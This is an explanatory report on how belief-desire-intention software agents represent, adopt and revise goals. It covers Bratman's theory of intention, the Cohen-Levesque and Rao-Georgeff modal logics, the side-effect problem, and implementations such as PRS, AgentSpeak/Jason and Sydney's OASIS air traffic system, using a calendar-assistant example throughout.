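# How belief-desire-intention agents represent, adopt and revise goals

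## What beliefs, desires, goals and intentions are in a software agent

An agent, in this report, is a computer program that senses its environment and acts on it without step-by-step direction. A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent chooses its actions using three kinds of record: beliefs about the current situation, desires about how that situation should be, and intentions, which are commitments it has already made. The design dates from the mid-1980s. In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Model of Agency*, Georgeff, Pell and colleagues list space shuttle fault diagnosis and factory process control among its applications. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff describe a system for sequencing arriving aircraft that was then on trial at Sydney airport.

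Terms such as "belief" and "intention" refer to ordinary parts of a program. According to Georgeff, a belief can be the value of a variable, a relational database or a formula in logic, and an intention can be a running thread that the system can interrupt.

The example throughout is a personal assistant that manages a user's calendar, taken from *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming* (Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff, 2011). The user wants the assistant to book a meeting, keep it booked when diaries change, and negotiate a new time if a key participant drops out. The assistant must not book any travel until the budget is approved, which may be outside its control. Its beliefs might include "Ben is free on Tuesday at ten". Its desires might include both a meeting this week and a week with no meetings. Once it has settled on Tuesday at ten and begun to act on that, it has an intention.

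### Bratman's account of intention

The idea of treating intentions as separate from beliefs and desires comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who developed it as a theory about people. Bratman (1987) started from intentions about the future, which people form long before they act, and treated them as elements of larger, partial plans. A common earlier view in philosophy was that beliefs and desires are enough to explain intentional action. On that view, someone who raises an arm to signal for a cab wants a cab and believes that raising an arm will get one, and the intention is only the relation between the action and that desire and belief.

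Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions in advance rather than deciding at the moment of action. Deliberation takes time, and people often have little of it when they have to act. They also need to coordinate with others and with their own later selves, which they can only do if some decisions are already settled.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman describes a traveller who intends to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening and so must decide how to get from the hotel to the airport. The afternoon limousine would work, but the traveller also intends to meet an old friend that afternoon, so the limousine is ruled out before any options are compared. The traveller then weighs speed and convenience against cost for the two that remain, a cab and a bus. Prior intentions thus determine what the traveller deliberates about and limit the options considered.

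An intention can rule out some options while leaving many details undecided. Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, describe someone who intends to buy a book but has not decided how to pay. Spending all their cash at lunch is compatible with that intention, but would not be if they intended to pay for the book with cash. An agent that fills in details early rules out more options than it needs to.

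None of this works if the agent keeps reopening what it has settled, so intentions must also resist reconsideration. This requirement is contentious. The philosopher Donald Davidson had compared an intention to an interim report. It reflects the agent's present view, and if that view turns out to be wrong, there is generally no reason to act on it. Bratman agrees that some news compels a rethink, above all the news that the intended act is impossible. But suppose someone chose the theatre over a piano concert and finds on arrival that the tickets cost more than expected. Rethinking the evening might lead to a better choice, but it would also take time and unsettle anything else that now depends on the first choice, and the gain may not justify this. Nor can people stop to calculate, at every piece of news, whether a rethink is worthwhile. They rely on habits instead, which Bratman judges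 by their long-run results. An agent can therefore be reasonable in carrying out an intention that it would reasonably have abandoned had it stopped to reconsider.

Bratman and colleagues turned this into a design for a machine. A filter discards options that conflict with existing intentions before the agent begins the demanding work of weighing options. Alongside it runs an override, a list of conditions under which the agent considers a conflicting option anyway. If the assistant has committed the user to a meeting on Tuesday at ten, the filter would discard an invitation to a product demonstration at that hour, but the override might let through a summons from the head of the company. The assistant would then weigh the summons against the meeting, and may still decide to keep the meeting. The override needs tuning, because the filter saves no work if the override is too sensitive, and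 the assistant misses important options if it is not sensitive enough.

Rao and Georgeff reached a similar conclusion from an engineering problem. In air traffic control, the wind can change while the computer is still working out the best landing order. A system that recalculates after every change spends its time calculating, but if it always carries out its decisions without reconsidering them, it acts on outdated information. They propose that the system store its current choice, which they call an intention, and reconsider it only when something significant has changed.

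Georgeff and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simulated robot collected points on a grid while the points changed value, appeared and vanished. One version replanned at every change, as classical decision theory prescribes. Another kept to its plan and replanned only at crucial moments. A third program, which never replanned, did better than the constant replanner while the grid changed slowly, but quickly fell behind as the pace rose. Georgeff concludes that an agent should commit and be able to reconsider at the right moments. The experiment gives little help in identifying those moments in a crowded calendar, which is a separate design problem.

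### One turn of the cycle

A BDI program runs as a loop. Its programmer supplies some initial beliefs and a library of plans, which are recipes written in advance. Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020), in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, say that a plan usually has a trigger (the kind of event it responds to), a context (a condition that must hold before it can start) and a body (a series of actions and subgoals). De Silva, Meneguzzi and Logan, in *BDI Agent Architectures*, reduce the loop to a few steps that have stayed much the same across three decades of systems.

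1. It updates its events and beliefs. The user has asked for a project meeting, and Ben has accepted another engagement. Both go on the queue of events, and the assistant deletes its belief that Ben is free on Tuesday at ten.
2. It takes an event from the queue, here the request for a meeting, and looks up the plans with a matching trigger. There are two: one uses an hour that everybody has free, the other tries to create such an hour.
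3. It tests the context of each plan against its beliefs. With Ben now busy, the calendars share no free hour, so only the second plan is applicable. The assistant selects it, and the plan becomes the root of a new intention.
4. It executes one step of one intention. The first step of this plan is a subgoal, "some hour is free for everyone", which joins the queue as a new event.

On the next turn of the loop, the assistant finds a plan for the subgoal and places it on top of the plan that called for the subgoal. An intention in a running program is therefore a stack of partly executed plans. When the top plan finishes, the one beneath it resumes. Because the assistant takes only one step per turn, it can receive news between any two steps.

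This loop keeps much of Bratman's picture. The stack persists from turn to turn, so the assistant does not choose afresh each time, and it leaves the means to a subgoal open until it gets there. But the filter is missing, because no step in the basic loop checks a new plan against the intentions already under way. Martha Pollack, writing in the panel with Georgeff and colleagues, makes the related point that programmers can use the Procedural Reasoning System, an early system of this type, to build applications that respect Bratman's claim about intentions or ones that do not.

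### Goal-plan trees

The plan library implies a structure that is easier to see in a drawing. Logan, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2017), in *Progressing Intention Progression*, define a goal-plan tree as a tree with a top-level goal at its root, the alternative plans for that goal beneath it, the steps of each plan beneath the plan, and so on down to actions. A small one for the assistant:

```
GOAL  the meeting is in every participant's calendar
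 |
 +-- PLAN 1  use a free hour          (if the calendars share one)
 |     +-- action   enter the meeting in every calendar
 |     +-- action   send the invitations
 |
 +-- PLAN 2  make an hour free        (if the calendars share none)
       +-- SUBGOAL  some hour is free for everyone
       |     +-- PLAN 2a  move one engagement   (if one person blocks an hour)
       |     |     +-- action   ask that person to move it
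       |     +-- PLAN 2b  try the next week     (if the meeting can wait)
       |           +-- action   read next week's calendars
       +-- action   enter the meeting in every calendar
       +-- action   send the invitations
```

The agent must complete every branch under a plan, but only one under a goal. It carries out an intention by following a path through the tree, and if Ben refuses to move his engagement, the tree shows what remains to try. An agent with several goals has several trees and must choose which one to advance at each turn. Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, treats the notation as a standard abstraction of a wide range of BDI platforms, but draws it slightly differently, with a single kind of goal node that requires either all of its children or just one.

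### Eventually, always, until

The condition "the meeting is in every calendar" is true or false at a single moment. Two of the assistant's three jobs concern stretches of time, and to describe these, researchers borrow operators from linear temporal logic. The operators apply to a trace, which is one possible sequence of the system's states and actions. The definitions below follow *A unified interaction-aware goal framework*, by Winikoff, Dastani and van Riemsdijk; φ and ψ stand for any conditions.

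| Operator | When it is true at a given moment | Example |
|---|---|---|
| eventually φ (◇φ) | φ holds at that moment or at some later one | At some point the meeting is in every calendar |
| always φ (□φ) | φ holds at that moment and at every later one | The user never has two meetings at the same hour |
| φ until ψ (φ U ψ) | ψ holds at that moment or at some later one, and φ holds at every moment before it | The assistant books no travel until the budget has approval |

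Two of these differ from their everyday meanings. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a meeting booked ten years late still satisfies it. "Until" requires the second condition to hold at some point. If the finance office never approves the budget, the formula is false on a trace in which the assistant never books anything, although most people would say that the assistant had obeyed. "Until" also does not specify what happens after approval, so an assistant that should then book the travel needs a further goal to do so.

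### Why the vocabulary is slippery

*Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) distinguishes three ways of describing the BDI model: as a philosophy of human planning, as a logic, and as a family of implementations. Key terms have different meanings in each. For Bratman, an intention is a distinctive state of mind. In Rao and Georgeff's logic, it corresponds to the set of possible worlds the agent intends to bring about. In a programming language, it is the stack of half-finished plans. Bratman and colleagues also reserve the word "plan" for what an agent has adopted, while programmers use it for the recipes in the library, most of which are idle at any given time.

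The terms "desire" and "goal" are used even less consistently. Rao and Georgeff say in a footnote that desires differ from goals because an agent may have many desires at once and they may be incompatible, but on the next page the axioms of their logic require desires to be consistent. Georgeff writes elsewhere that desires are "more commonly though somewhat loosely" called goals. De Silva and colleagues describe goals as desires from the start, and add that the goals an agent has adopted in a programming language still "function more like desires in BDI logics". The claim that an agent cannot have conflicting goals may therefore be an axiom in a logic but false of a working program, without either side having made a mistake.

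In this report, a desire is something the agent would like to be the case. Desires may conflict, and the agent need not act on them. A goal is something the agent has chosen to pursue. An intention is a commitment to a goal or to a course of action and, in a programming language, the partly executed plan that carries it out. There are four main views on what choosing a goal consists of.

- In the logical tradition of Rao and Georgeff, a goal is a consistent choice among possible futures: the assistant has the goal of booking the meeting if the meeting gets booked in all the futures it has selected.
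- In BDI programming systems, as Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, in *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems*, describe them, a goal is an event that triggers a plan.
- For de Boer, Hindriks and colleagues (2002), in *Agent Programming with Declarative Goals*, and for Winikoff and colleagues in their own proposal, a goal needs an explicit description of the state to be reached, which the agent stores separately from any plan for reaching it.
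- van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, define a goal as any preferred course of events that the agent has chosen to put effort into bringing about, so that keeping the meeting booked counts as much as booking it.

How a program represents a goal affects what it can do. Suppose a colleague enters the meeting in everyone's calendar while the assistant is still writing to Ben. If the assistant has stored a description of the result, it can check whether the goal has been achieved and stop. If its goal was only the event that triggered the plan, it has nothing to check and will go on writing to Ben. Designs also differ on how an agent adopts a goal, whether it may hold two goals that cannot both succeed, when it should give a goal up, and what should happen to its goals when its beliefs change. Another practical question is whether explicit goals make an agent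 easier to predict and control.

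## Goals as consistent choices among possible futures

The calendar assistant's week could go in many ways. Ben might move his engagement so the meeting happens on Tuesday, the meeting might slip to the following week, or the participants might never find a free hour. Logicians call each complete course of events a possible world, and say that an agent believes whatever is true in all the worlds it regards as possible. The logical account defines goals similarly, as whatever is true in every world the agent has chosen.

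This approach lets a designer prove things about goals. If the assistant has selected at least one world, it cannot have both the goal that the meeting take place on Tuesday and the goal that it not do so, because no world contains both outcomes. The designer can also settle how goals relate to beliefs before writing any code, by comparing the corresponding sets of worlds.

### Persistent goals

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, developed one of the first logics of this kind. Each world in their logic is a single, unbranching sequence of events. The agent has one set of worlds it believes possible and another set it has chosen, and every chosen world must also belong to the first set. Cohen and Levesque call this condition realism, and it stops the agent from choosing a future that it thinks cannot happen.

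Choice alone is too weak for a theory of intention, since an agent could choose one set of worlds now and a different set a moment later. Cohen and Levesque therefore define a persistent goal, which Creel (2005), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, sets out in full. For an agent x and a condition p, in slightly simplified notation:

```
PGOAL(x, p)  ≡
  choice:            GOAL(x, LATER p)
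  belief:         ∧  BEL(x, ¬p)
  persistence:    ∧  BEFORE( BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p),  ¬GOAL(x, LATER p) )
```

Let p be "the meeting is in every calendar". LATER p means that p is false now and will be true at some later time, so the choice clause requires that the meeting eventually gets into every calendar in all the worlds the assistant has chosen. The belief clause requires the assistant to believe that the meeting is not yet in every calendar. BEFORE(A, B) means that B does not come true unless A has come true first. The persistence clause therefore allows the assistant to drop the goal only after it believes either that the meeting is in every calendar or that it never will be.

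An assistant built to this definition would keep trying to book the meeting after the user had cancelled the project. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) adds a condition q, usually the agent's reason for having the goal, and lets the agent drop the goal if it believes q is false. If q is "the user wants this meeting", the assistant may stop trying to book the meeting once it believes the user doesn't want it. A subgoal can have the goal above it as its q, so that the assistant wants a free hour only as long as it wants the meeting.

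Cohen and Levesque then define intention from belief and goal, without adding a third basic attitude:

```
INTEND(x, a)  ≡  PGOAL( x, DONE(x, BEL(x, HAPPENS a)? ; a) )
```

The question mark turns a condition into a test, and the semicolon means "followed by". An agent therefore intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that it was about to happen. Requiring this belief excludes accidents. If a fault sends the invitations while the assistant believes it is only saving a draft, the assistant has sent them without fulfilling its intention to do so.

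Intending a state of affairs needs a longer definition, because the agent may not yet know how to bring it about. The agent must believe that some course of action will do so, and the course it actually takes must occur in at least one of the worlds it has chosen. Suppose the assistant means to free an hour by asking Ben, and it deletes nobody's engagements in any world it has chosen. If it then deletes Ben's engagement by mistake, the hour is free but the assistant hasn't fulfilled its intention.

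The best argument for this style of definition is a result about teams. Levesque and colleagues imagine two drivers, A and B, who agree that A will lead until B knows the way home. If each driver merely intends to do their part, A may realise that A does not know where B lives, drop the goal as impossible and speed off, leaving B puzzled. So they define a joint persistent goal, which binds the pair until both believe, and each knows that the other believes, that the goal is achieved or impossible. They prove that a driver who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible then has a persistent goal of making this known to the other. If B recognises the road home, B will therefore signal before turning off, without needing a separate rule about signalling. According to Creel, this theory of joint intention underlies both STEAM, Milind Tambe's architecture for teams of agents,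 and an industrial robotics system by Nicholas Jennings.

### Worlds that branch

When the assistant considers the coming week, it does not know whether Ben will agree to move, and it has not decided whether to ask him. If each possible world is a single timeline, both the unknown answer and the undecided choice are represented as differences between worlds. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) separates them by making each world a time tree, with one past and a branching future. Branches within a tree represent the agent's options, and differences between trees represent what it does not know. A condition is *inevitable* if it holds on every path through a tree from the present moment, and *optional* if it holds on at least one.

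Three accessibility relations link the agent's current situation to three sets of trees: those it believes possible, those it has as goals and those it intends. The agent believes, has as a goal or intends whatever is true in all the trees of the relevant set. Rao and Georgeff treat intention as a basic attitude alongside belief and goals, so they can define it without fixing how long it lasts. They add rules for keeping and dropping intentions separately.

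What connects the three sets is pruning. A sub-world of a tree has the same past and the same facts, but may lack some of the branches:

```
BELIEF WORLD            GOAL WORLD              INTENTION WORLD
now                     now                     now
 +-- ask Ben             +-- ask Ben             +-- ask Ben
 +-- try next week       +-- try next week
 +-- do nothing
```

Every belief world must have a goal world as a sub-world, and every goal world must have an intention world as a sub-world. Rao and Georgeff call this requirement strong realism. Its main consequence is that if every goal world has a path on which the meeting gets booked, the assistant must believe that it can book the meeting. This follows because each belief world contains a goal world, and pruning never adds a path, so each belief world has such a path too. The assistant need not believe that it will book the meeting,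 which seems right because the booking depends on Ben.

In the logic, an agent that intends to perform a single basic action next will attempt it. The environment determines whether the attempt succeeds, and the trees label success and failure separately. Failing also differs from not trying, since a thief who fails to rob a bank leaves the world in a different state from one who never tried.

### The dentist and the pain

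A patient who firmly believes that fillings always hurt goes to the dentist to have a tooth filled. Most people would say that the patient intends the filling but not the pain. If the filling turned out to be painless, the patient would have no reason to seek pain elsewhere. A logic of intention should preserve this distinction, and the difficulty of doing so is known as the side-effect problem.

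Realism requires every world an agent chooses to be one it believes possible. Cohen and Levesque's patient believes that a filling always hurts, so pain occurs in every world the patient has chosen and is therefore a goal. Cohen and Levesque reply that it need not be a persistent goal. A patient who hears of a new anaesthetic can drop the goal without first believing that the pain has happened or that it never will. An intention requires persistence, so the patient does not intend the pain.

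Rao and Georgeff reply that this defence depends on the patient changing their mind, so it does not cover a patient who never doubts that fillings hurt. Creel lists the inference from filling to pain as invalid even for such a patient, and it can fail. If the dentist retires, the patient may drop the goal of having the filling, and with it the goal of pain, without thinking that pain has become impossible. But if the filling goes ahead and the patient always knows whether it hurts, the goal of pain lasts until the pain arrives, as a persistent goal should. The objection therefore holds in the ordinary case, where the patient gets the tooth filled.

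Rao and Georgeff's own solution uses a gap in strong realism. Every belief world must contain a goal world, but there may be further goal worlds that lie inside no belief world. In their example, the patient has one belief world and two goal worlds, each with its own intention world:

| World | Lies inside the belief world? | Filling | Pain with the filling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief world | – | An option | Always |
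| Goal world 1 and its intention world | Yes | On every path | Yes |
| Goal world 2 and its intention world | No | On every path | No |

The filling happens in both goal worlds and both intention worlds, so the patient has it as a goal and intends it. Pain is missing from one goal world and one intention world, so it is neither a goal nor an intention, no matter how firmly the patient expects it. The patient can still use that expectation in planning, for example by deciding to take along a strong painkiller.

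The solution works, but it weakens the idea behind the position. Goal world 2, the painless world, is included to block an inference, and the patient believes it cannot happen. Including such worlds makes it harder to read the chosen futures as ones among which the agent is really choosing.

### Three degrees of realism

Rao and Georgeff's companion paper, *Asymmetry Thesis and Side-Effect Problems in Linear-Time and Branching-Time Intention Logics* (1991), evaluates both logics against another of Bratman's principles, the asymmetry thesis, which holds that an agent's beliefs and intentions should be consistent but need not be complete. The assistant should not intend to book the meeting while believing that it won't, but it may intend to book it while having no belief about whether it will succeed. The paper finds that Cohen and Levesque's logic captures some aspects of the thesis but does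 not solve every side-effect problem, while Rao and Georgeff's earlier logic solves all the side-effect problems but captures only a weak form of the thesis. Rao and Georgeff therefore propose a compromise, weak realism.

| Condition | Relation between the worlds | Consequence for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Every goal world is a belief world | If it believes that Monday is a holiday, it has the goal that Monday be a holiday |
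| Strong realism | Every belief world contains a goal world as a sub-world | It can have the goal of booking the meeting only if it believes that it can |
| Weak realism | At least one world is both a belief world and a goal world | It can have the goal of booking the meeting unless it believes that it cannot |

The difference between strong and weak realism matters when the assistant is unsure of its own abilities. Suppose it does not know whether the calendar server is working. In one of its belief worlds the server is down and no path leads to a booked meeting, so the assistant cannot adopt the goal under strong realism, but under weak realism it can adopt the goal and try. Weak realism also allows the painless filling, since it requires only some overlap between the two sets.

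By 1995 Rao and Georgeff had stopped looking for a single correct condition. In *BDI Agents* they describe twelve systems, which differ in how the sets of worlds overlap and how the trees fit inside each other, and recommend choosing one to suit the application. This is sensible engineering advice, although it means that the designer, rather than the logic, now determines how an agent's goals must relate to its beliefs.

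### From a decision tree to three sets of worlds

Rao and Georgeff (2013) derive the goal worlds from a decision tree in *Deliberation and its Role in the Formation of Intentions*, a 1991 conference paper that appeared online in 2013. A decision tree is the standard diagram for choice under uncertainty. It has decision nodes, where the agent chooses; chance nodes, where the environment determines what happens; and a payoff at the end of each path.

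Their example is Phil, a member of the US House of Representatives who is sure to keep his seat if he runs for it again. He could run for the Senate instead, and he can commission a poll before deciding. Winning a Senate seat is worth 300, keeping the House seat 200 and losing the Senate race 100. The chance that the poll favours a switch is 0.42.

1. Start at the root of the tree and find a chance node, such as the result of the poll.
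2. For each possible outcome, copy the whole tree, delete the chance node and connect the branch that led to it directly to whatever follows that outcome. One copy now has a favourable poll and the other an unfavourable one.
3. Repeat until no chance nodes remain. An outcome such as winning the Senate race appears at several places in the original tree, and each copy must settle it the same way everywhere. Phil ends up with four trees: a favourable or unfavourable poll, combined with a win or a loss.
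4. Give each tree a probability by multiplying the chances of the outcomes it assumes. The probabilities belong to the belief worlds.
5. Attach the payoffs to the paths. These trees are the goal worlds. Phil could also retire, but he does not take that option seriously, so it is present in his belief worlds and absent from his goal worlds.
6. Apply a decision rule and keep only the best paths. What remains are the intention worlds.

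The result depends on the decision rule. If Phil wants the best worst case, he runs for the House whatever the poll result, because the House guarantees 200 and the Senate race could leave him with 100. If he maximises expected value, he should run for the Senate when his chance of winning exceeds one half, and he can use the poll to judge whether it does. In that case, he has a conditional intention to hold the poll, then run for the Senate if the result is favourable and for the House otherwise.

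The 1995 paper uses this conversion to defend the three attitudes against decision theorists who doubted the need for them. Beliefs, desires and intentions are the probabilities, payoffs and selected paths of a decision tree, stored separately. When nobody can supply the numbers, yes-or-no values can replace them, so that the agent either believes something or doesn't, and the logic still applies.

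But the conversion conflicts with the solution to the dentist problem. In the deliberation paper, strong realism applies in both directions, so every goal world must also be a sub-world of some belief world. This rules out the goal worlds with a painless filling, which the solution relied on. If a filling hurts on every path of every belief world, it hurts on every path of every sub-world, and the pain becomes a goal again. Rao and Georgeff call these conditions very strong and say that they can be relaxed. A designer who wants to derive goals from payoffs and keep side effects out of them will need one of the relaxed versions.

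### Conflict outside the logic

The 1995 paper's footnote on desires conflicts with its axioms because of a change of name. In 1991 the consistency axiom applied to goals, which Rao and Georgeff defined as chosen desires. In 1995 they renamed the goal worlds "desire-accessible" and kept the axiom, which requires at least one such world. No world can satisfy both the assistant's desire for a meeting this week and its desire for a week without meetings, so the logic cannot represent the two desires together. Dropping the requirement would not help, because if there were no desire-accessible worlds, every condition would count as a desire.

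The 1995 paper opens with an air traffic system whose operators ask it to land one aircraft at 19:00, land another at 19:01 and get as many aircraft as possible onto the runway. It notes that the system may be unable to do all of these at once. The logic cannot represent these conflicting requests as desires, so it applies only after someone has resolved the conflict. This restriction is defensible where payoffs exist, because a goal is meant to be a choice and the decision tree provides a way to make it. Without payoffs, the logic still requires a consistent set of goals but offers no way to arrive at one.

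### Goals that follow from other goals

The definition also makes every logical consequence of a goal a goal, which is harder to accept. If p is true in every goal world and q follows logically from p, then q is true in every goal world too. An assistant whose goal is to have the meeting in every calendar also has the goal that either the meeting be in every calendar or the office burn down. It also has every logical truth as a goal. Rao and Georgeff's solution to the dentist problem works because the patient only believes that there is a link between filling and pain. If the link were a matter of logic, or if the patient also had it as a goal, the patient would have the pain as a goal too.

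Rao and Georgeff acknowledge the problem, which is called logical omniscience in logics of belief. They point to a weaker semantics by the logician Brian Chellas that would partly solve it, but they keep the standard one. Cohen and Levesque's theory partly avoids the problem because it requires an agent to believe that a persistent goal is currently false. A consistent agent cannot believe that a logical truth is false, so no logical truth can be a persistent goal. The problem remains for the simpler goals used to define persistent goals.

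Someone using the logic to prove that the assistant will book the meeting can ignore the extra goals, since a booked meeting already satisfies them. But the logic cannot provide an accurate list of what the assistant is working on, because the extra goals would appear on it too.

### Singh's counterexamples

Munindar Singh's 1992 critique of Cohen and Levesque's theory, which Creel recounts, begins from one of the theory's main theorems. If an agent has a persistent goal p, is always right when it believes p, and does not come to believe p impossible before dropping the goal, then p will eventually be true. Cohen and Levesque assume that no agent pursues an unachieved goal for ever, so the agent must eventually drop this one. By the definition of a persistent goal, it must first believe that p is achieved or impossible. The theorem's conditions rule out the belief that p is impossible, so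 the agent must believe p, and since it is right about p, p is true.

In Singh's example, p is the proposition that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, is on top of Mount Everest. Singh could have p as a persistent goal, always be right about whether Kohl is there, and never conclude that p is impossible. The theorem then implies that Kohl will reach the summit, though it doesn't require either man to act.

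*Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) replaces the faulty assumption with a weaker one. An agent with a persistent goal must eventually form a plan that it believes will work, unless it comes to think the goal impossible. The goal then comes true if the agent is right about the plan, so having the goal is no longer enough to make it come true. However, an agent that wants Kohl on Everest must still eventually believe in a plan for getting him there.

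Singh also shows that an agent cannot intend the same action twice in a row. An assistant that has just sent a reminder believes it has done so, and it cannot have a persistent goal of bringing about what it believes is already true. Creel and colleagues respond by attaching an expected outcome to each intention. A lumberjack intends each swing of the axe to deepen the cut, and the assistant might send a second reminder to reach people who missed the first. This covers most practical cases, but not those in which an agent wants exactly the same outcome from both actions.

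The remaining counterexample concerns agents doing several things at once. The original definition requires the agent to believe, before it starts, that the entire sequence of actions is about to happen, but an assistant arranging a meeting and a trip at the same time rarely knows in what order it will take the steps. Creel and colleagues therefore distinguish a weak intention, which is a commitment without a complete plan, from a strong one, which includes a plan that the agent believes will succeed. Weak intentions are close to Bratman's partial plans. The standard for a strong intention is very high. If the assistant asks Ben to move his engagement and thinks he may refuse, it does not strongly intend to free the hour.

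The revised theory still has part of the side-effect problem and all of the logical omniscience problem, but the exchange partly supports the logicians' approach. Because the definitions were exact, Singh could derive absurd results from them, and Creel and colleagues, who accept his criticisms, could trace each result to a particular clause or assumption and change it.

### From the logic to a running program

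Rao and Georgeff's idealised interpreter keeps sets of beliefs, desires and intentions that contain all their own logical consequences. They acknowledged in 1995 that no program can compute the proofs this requires. Even a weaker theorem prover could take unbounded time to answer, making it unsuitable for a system that has to act while aircraft are approaching.

Their working systems therefore simplify heavily. The program stores only beliefs about the current state of the world, expressed as simple facts without "or" or "if". Plans written in advance replace reasoning about what could be achieved. A stack of partly executed plans replaces the intention worlds. Rao and Georgeff describe this stack as an efficient way of capturing the paths through those worlds, since the program works out each path only when needed. The program has nothing it can inspect that corresponds to the goal worlds.

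The usual reply is that the logic is a specification. According to Creel, Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a guide for designers, not as something for agents to reason with. Rao and Georgeff suggest using a theorem prover offline to study an agent's behaviour before deployment, and they had already described a way to check some behaviours automatically. There has also been progress on the logic. In 2004, Andreas Herzig and Dominique Longin published a simplified version of Cohen and Levesque's theory with a complete set of axioms, although it defines intention without reference to actions.

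A specification is useful only if one can tell whether a program meets it, and this is the weakest point of the possible-worlds account. Creel repeats agent researcher Michael Wooldridge's complaint that possible worlds have no grounding in an agent's architecture. Nothing in the assistant's code determines which futures it has chosen, so a designer has to decide which worlds to attribute to it. In the Sydney air traffic system, an aircraft could reach the runway on time by many routes, speeds and altitudes, but the programmers chose among these futures before the system ran, by giving the aircraft agents plans for only the most fuel-efficient ones.

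## Goals as events that trigger plans

The engineers who built the first BDI systems wanted robots to act in time. Georgeff and Lansky (1987), in *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, describe planning software that worked out a complete course of action before the robot moved. It searched through sequences of basic actions, which can take exponentially more time as plans get longer, and the robot had to wait for the search to finish however urgent the situation was. Much of the search was also premature, because some choices can't be made until the plan is under way. A driver heading for the airport, for example, finds out which lane to take only on the way. People also learn most of their plans or are told them, rather than working them out from basic actions.

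Georgeff and Lansky's alternative is to write procedures in advance and let the agent look up a suitable one when it needs it. A goal then only has to start the search. To book a meeting, the calendar assistant needs an event labelled "book this meeting" and a library in which some plans carry the same label. It does not have to represent the futures in which the meeting takes place. Matching labels is quick, and the assistant can leave each further choice until it has the relevant information. If programmers know a job well enough to write down its procedures, it is hard to see what a richer notion of a goal would add.

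### The Procedural Reasoning System

Georgeff and Lansky's Procedural Reasoning System (PRS) has the beliefs, goals, plan library and stack of the basic BDI loop. The body of each plan, or procedure, consists of subgoals rather than basic actions. Each procedure also has an invocation condition that specifies when it is useful. This condition can refer to goals, beliefs or both, so the same mechanism can pursue a task and respond to new information. Some procedures concern the system's own reasoning, such as how to choose among several applicable procedures.

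PRS controlled Flakey, a robot at the research institute SRI International, in tests where the robot acted as an astronaut's assistant. Flakey planned a route to another room, followed the corridors, avoided obstacles and stopped when something blocked its path completely. When a person typed in a simulated jet fault, Flakey interrupted its task and diagnosed the fault using procedures from NASA's space shuttle. These runs showed that the design could control a real robot, but the paper does not time them against a conventional planner, so they do not show how much time it saved.

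Goals in PRS still had some content, since a programmer could write a goal to achieve a condition, test it, or preserve it throughout a period. A smaller language later treated goals purely as events that trigger plans.

### A meeting in AgentSpeak(L)

Anand Rao introduced AgentSpeak(L) in 1996 as a stripped-down version of PRS. Part of the calendar assistant might look like this:

```
P1  +!booked(M) : free_hour(M,H)
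       <- enter(M,H); invite(M,H).
P2  +!booked(M) : not free_hour(M,_)
       <- !hour_freed(M); ?free_hour(M,H); enter(M,H); invite(M,H).
P3  +!hour_freed(M) : one_blocker(M,P)
       <- ask_to_move(P).
P4  +!hour_freed(M) : can_wait(M)
       <- read_next_week(M).
```

The trigger comes before the colon, the context condition between the colon and the arrow, and the body after the arrow. An exclamation mark introduces a goal to achieve, a question mark introduces a test of the agent's beliefs, and "+!" means that a goal has just been added. Capital letters are variables, so M can be any meeting.

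Suppose the user asks for meeting m1, the calendars share no free hour, and only Ben's engagement stands in the way.

| What happens | Stack of plans, top plan first |
|---|---|
| The request creates the event +!booked(m1). P1 and P2 have the right trigger, but only P2's context holds. | P2 |
| The first step of P2 creates the event +!hour_freed(m1). P3 and P4 are both applicable, and the assistant takes the first. | P3, P2 |
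| P3 asks Ben to move his engagement. He refuses, and the action fails. | P3, P2 (suspended) |
| The interpreter creates the event -!hour_freed(m1), which means that the goal has failed, and finds no plan for it. | Empty |

The last two rows depend on the interpreter. Rao allowed events of the form "-!" in his definition but did not explain what they meant. Hübner, Bordini and Wooldridge defined their meaning for Jason, a widely used interpreter for an extended AgentSpeak, in *Programming Declarative Goals Using Plan Patterns* (2006). When a plan fails, Jason suspends the intention and looks for a plan that handles the failure. If the library has none, Jason discards the event and the whole intention.

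In this example, the goal is lost because one plan failed. The assistant never tries P4, although the meeting could have waited a week. If Ben changes his mind an hour later, the assistant updates its beliefs but does nothing else, because Jason discarded the stack that held the only record of the user's request. Designs with explicit goals distinguish the failure of a plan from the failure of its goal.

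A programmer can prevent this by adding a fifth plan:

```
P5  -!hour_freed(M) : true <- !hour_freed(M).
```

Jason puts P5 on top of the failed P3, and P5 posts the goal again. If the goal is then achieved, Jason removes both plans and P2 continues. But P3 is still applicable and still comes first, so the assistant may keep asking Ben. To prevent this, the programmer has to record the refusal as a belief and test for it in P3's context. Other systems automate some of this. According to de Silva and colleagues, an agent written in the commercial language JACK tries another applicable plan when one fails, and if none works, it returns to the parent goal and looks for alternatives there.

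### OASIS at Sydney airport

The air traffic system at Sydney, called OASIS, took the design out of the laboratory. Ljungberg and Lucas (1992), in *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System*, explain how they built it on PRS. Each arriving aircraft has its own agent, and five other agents handle matters that concern all the aircraft, such as the landing order and the wind. One of the plans, paraphrased here, checks on an aircraft's progress:

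```
Name        Verify Aircraft Progress
Invocation  the aircraft has arrived at a checkpoint
Context     the database holds an estimated time and a permitted error
Body        compare the actual time with the estimate;
            if the difference is too large, construct a new plan
```

Georgeff and Lansky wanted a mixture of persistence and quick reaction. In their worked example, an aircraft reaches a radio beacon one minute late. Its agent withdraws an earlier instruction to slow from 300 to 280 knots, so the aircraft can still land at its assigned time. If the delay had been too long to make up, the agent would have asked for a new landing time, and the aircraft behind would have needed one too.

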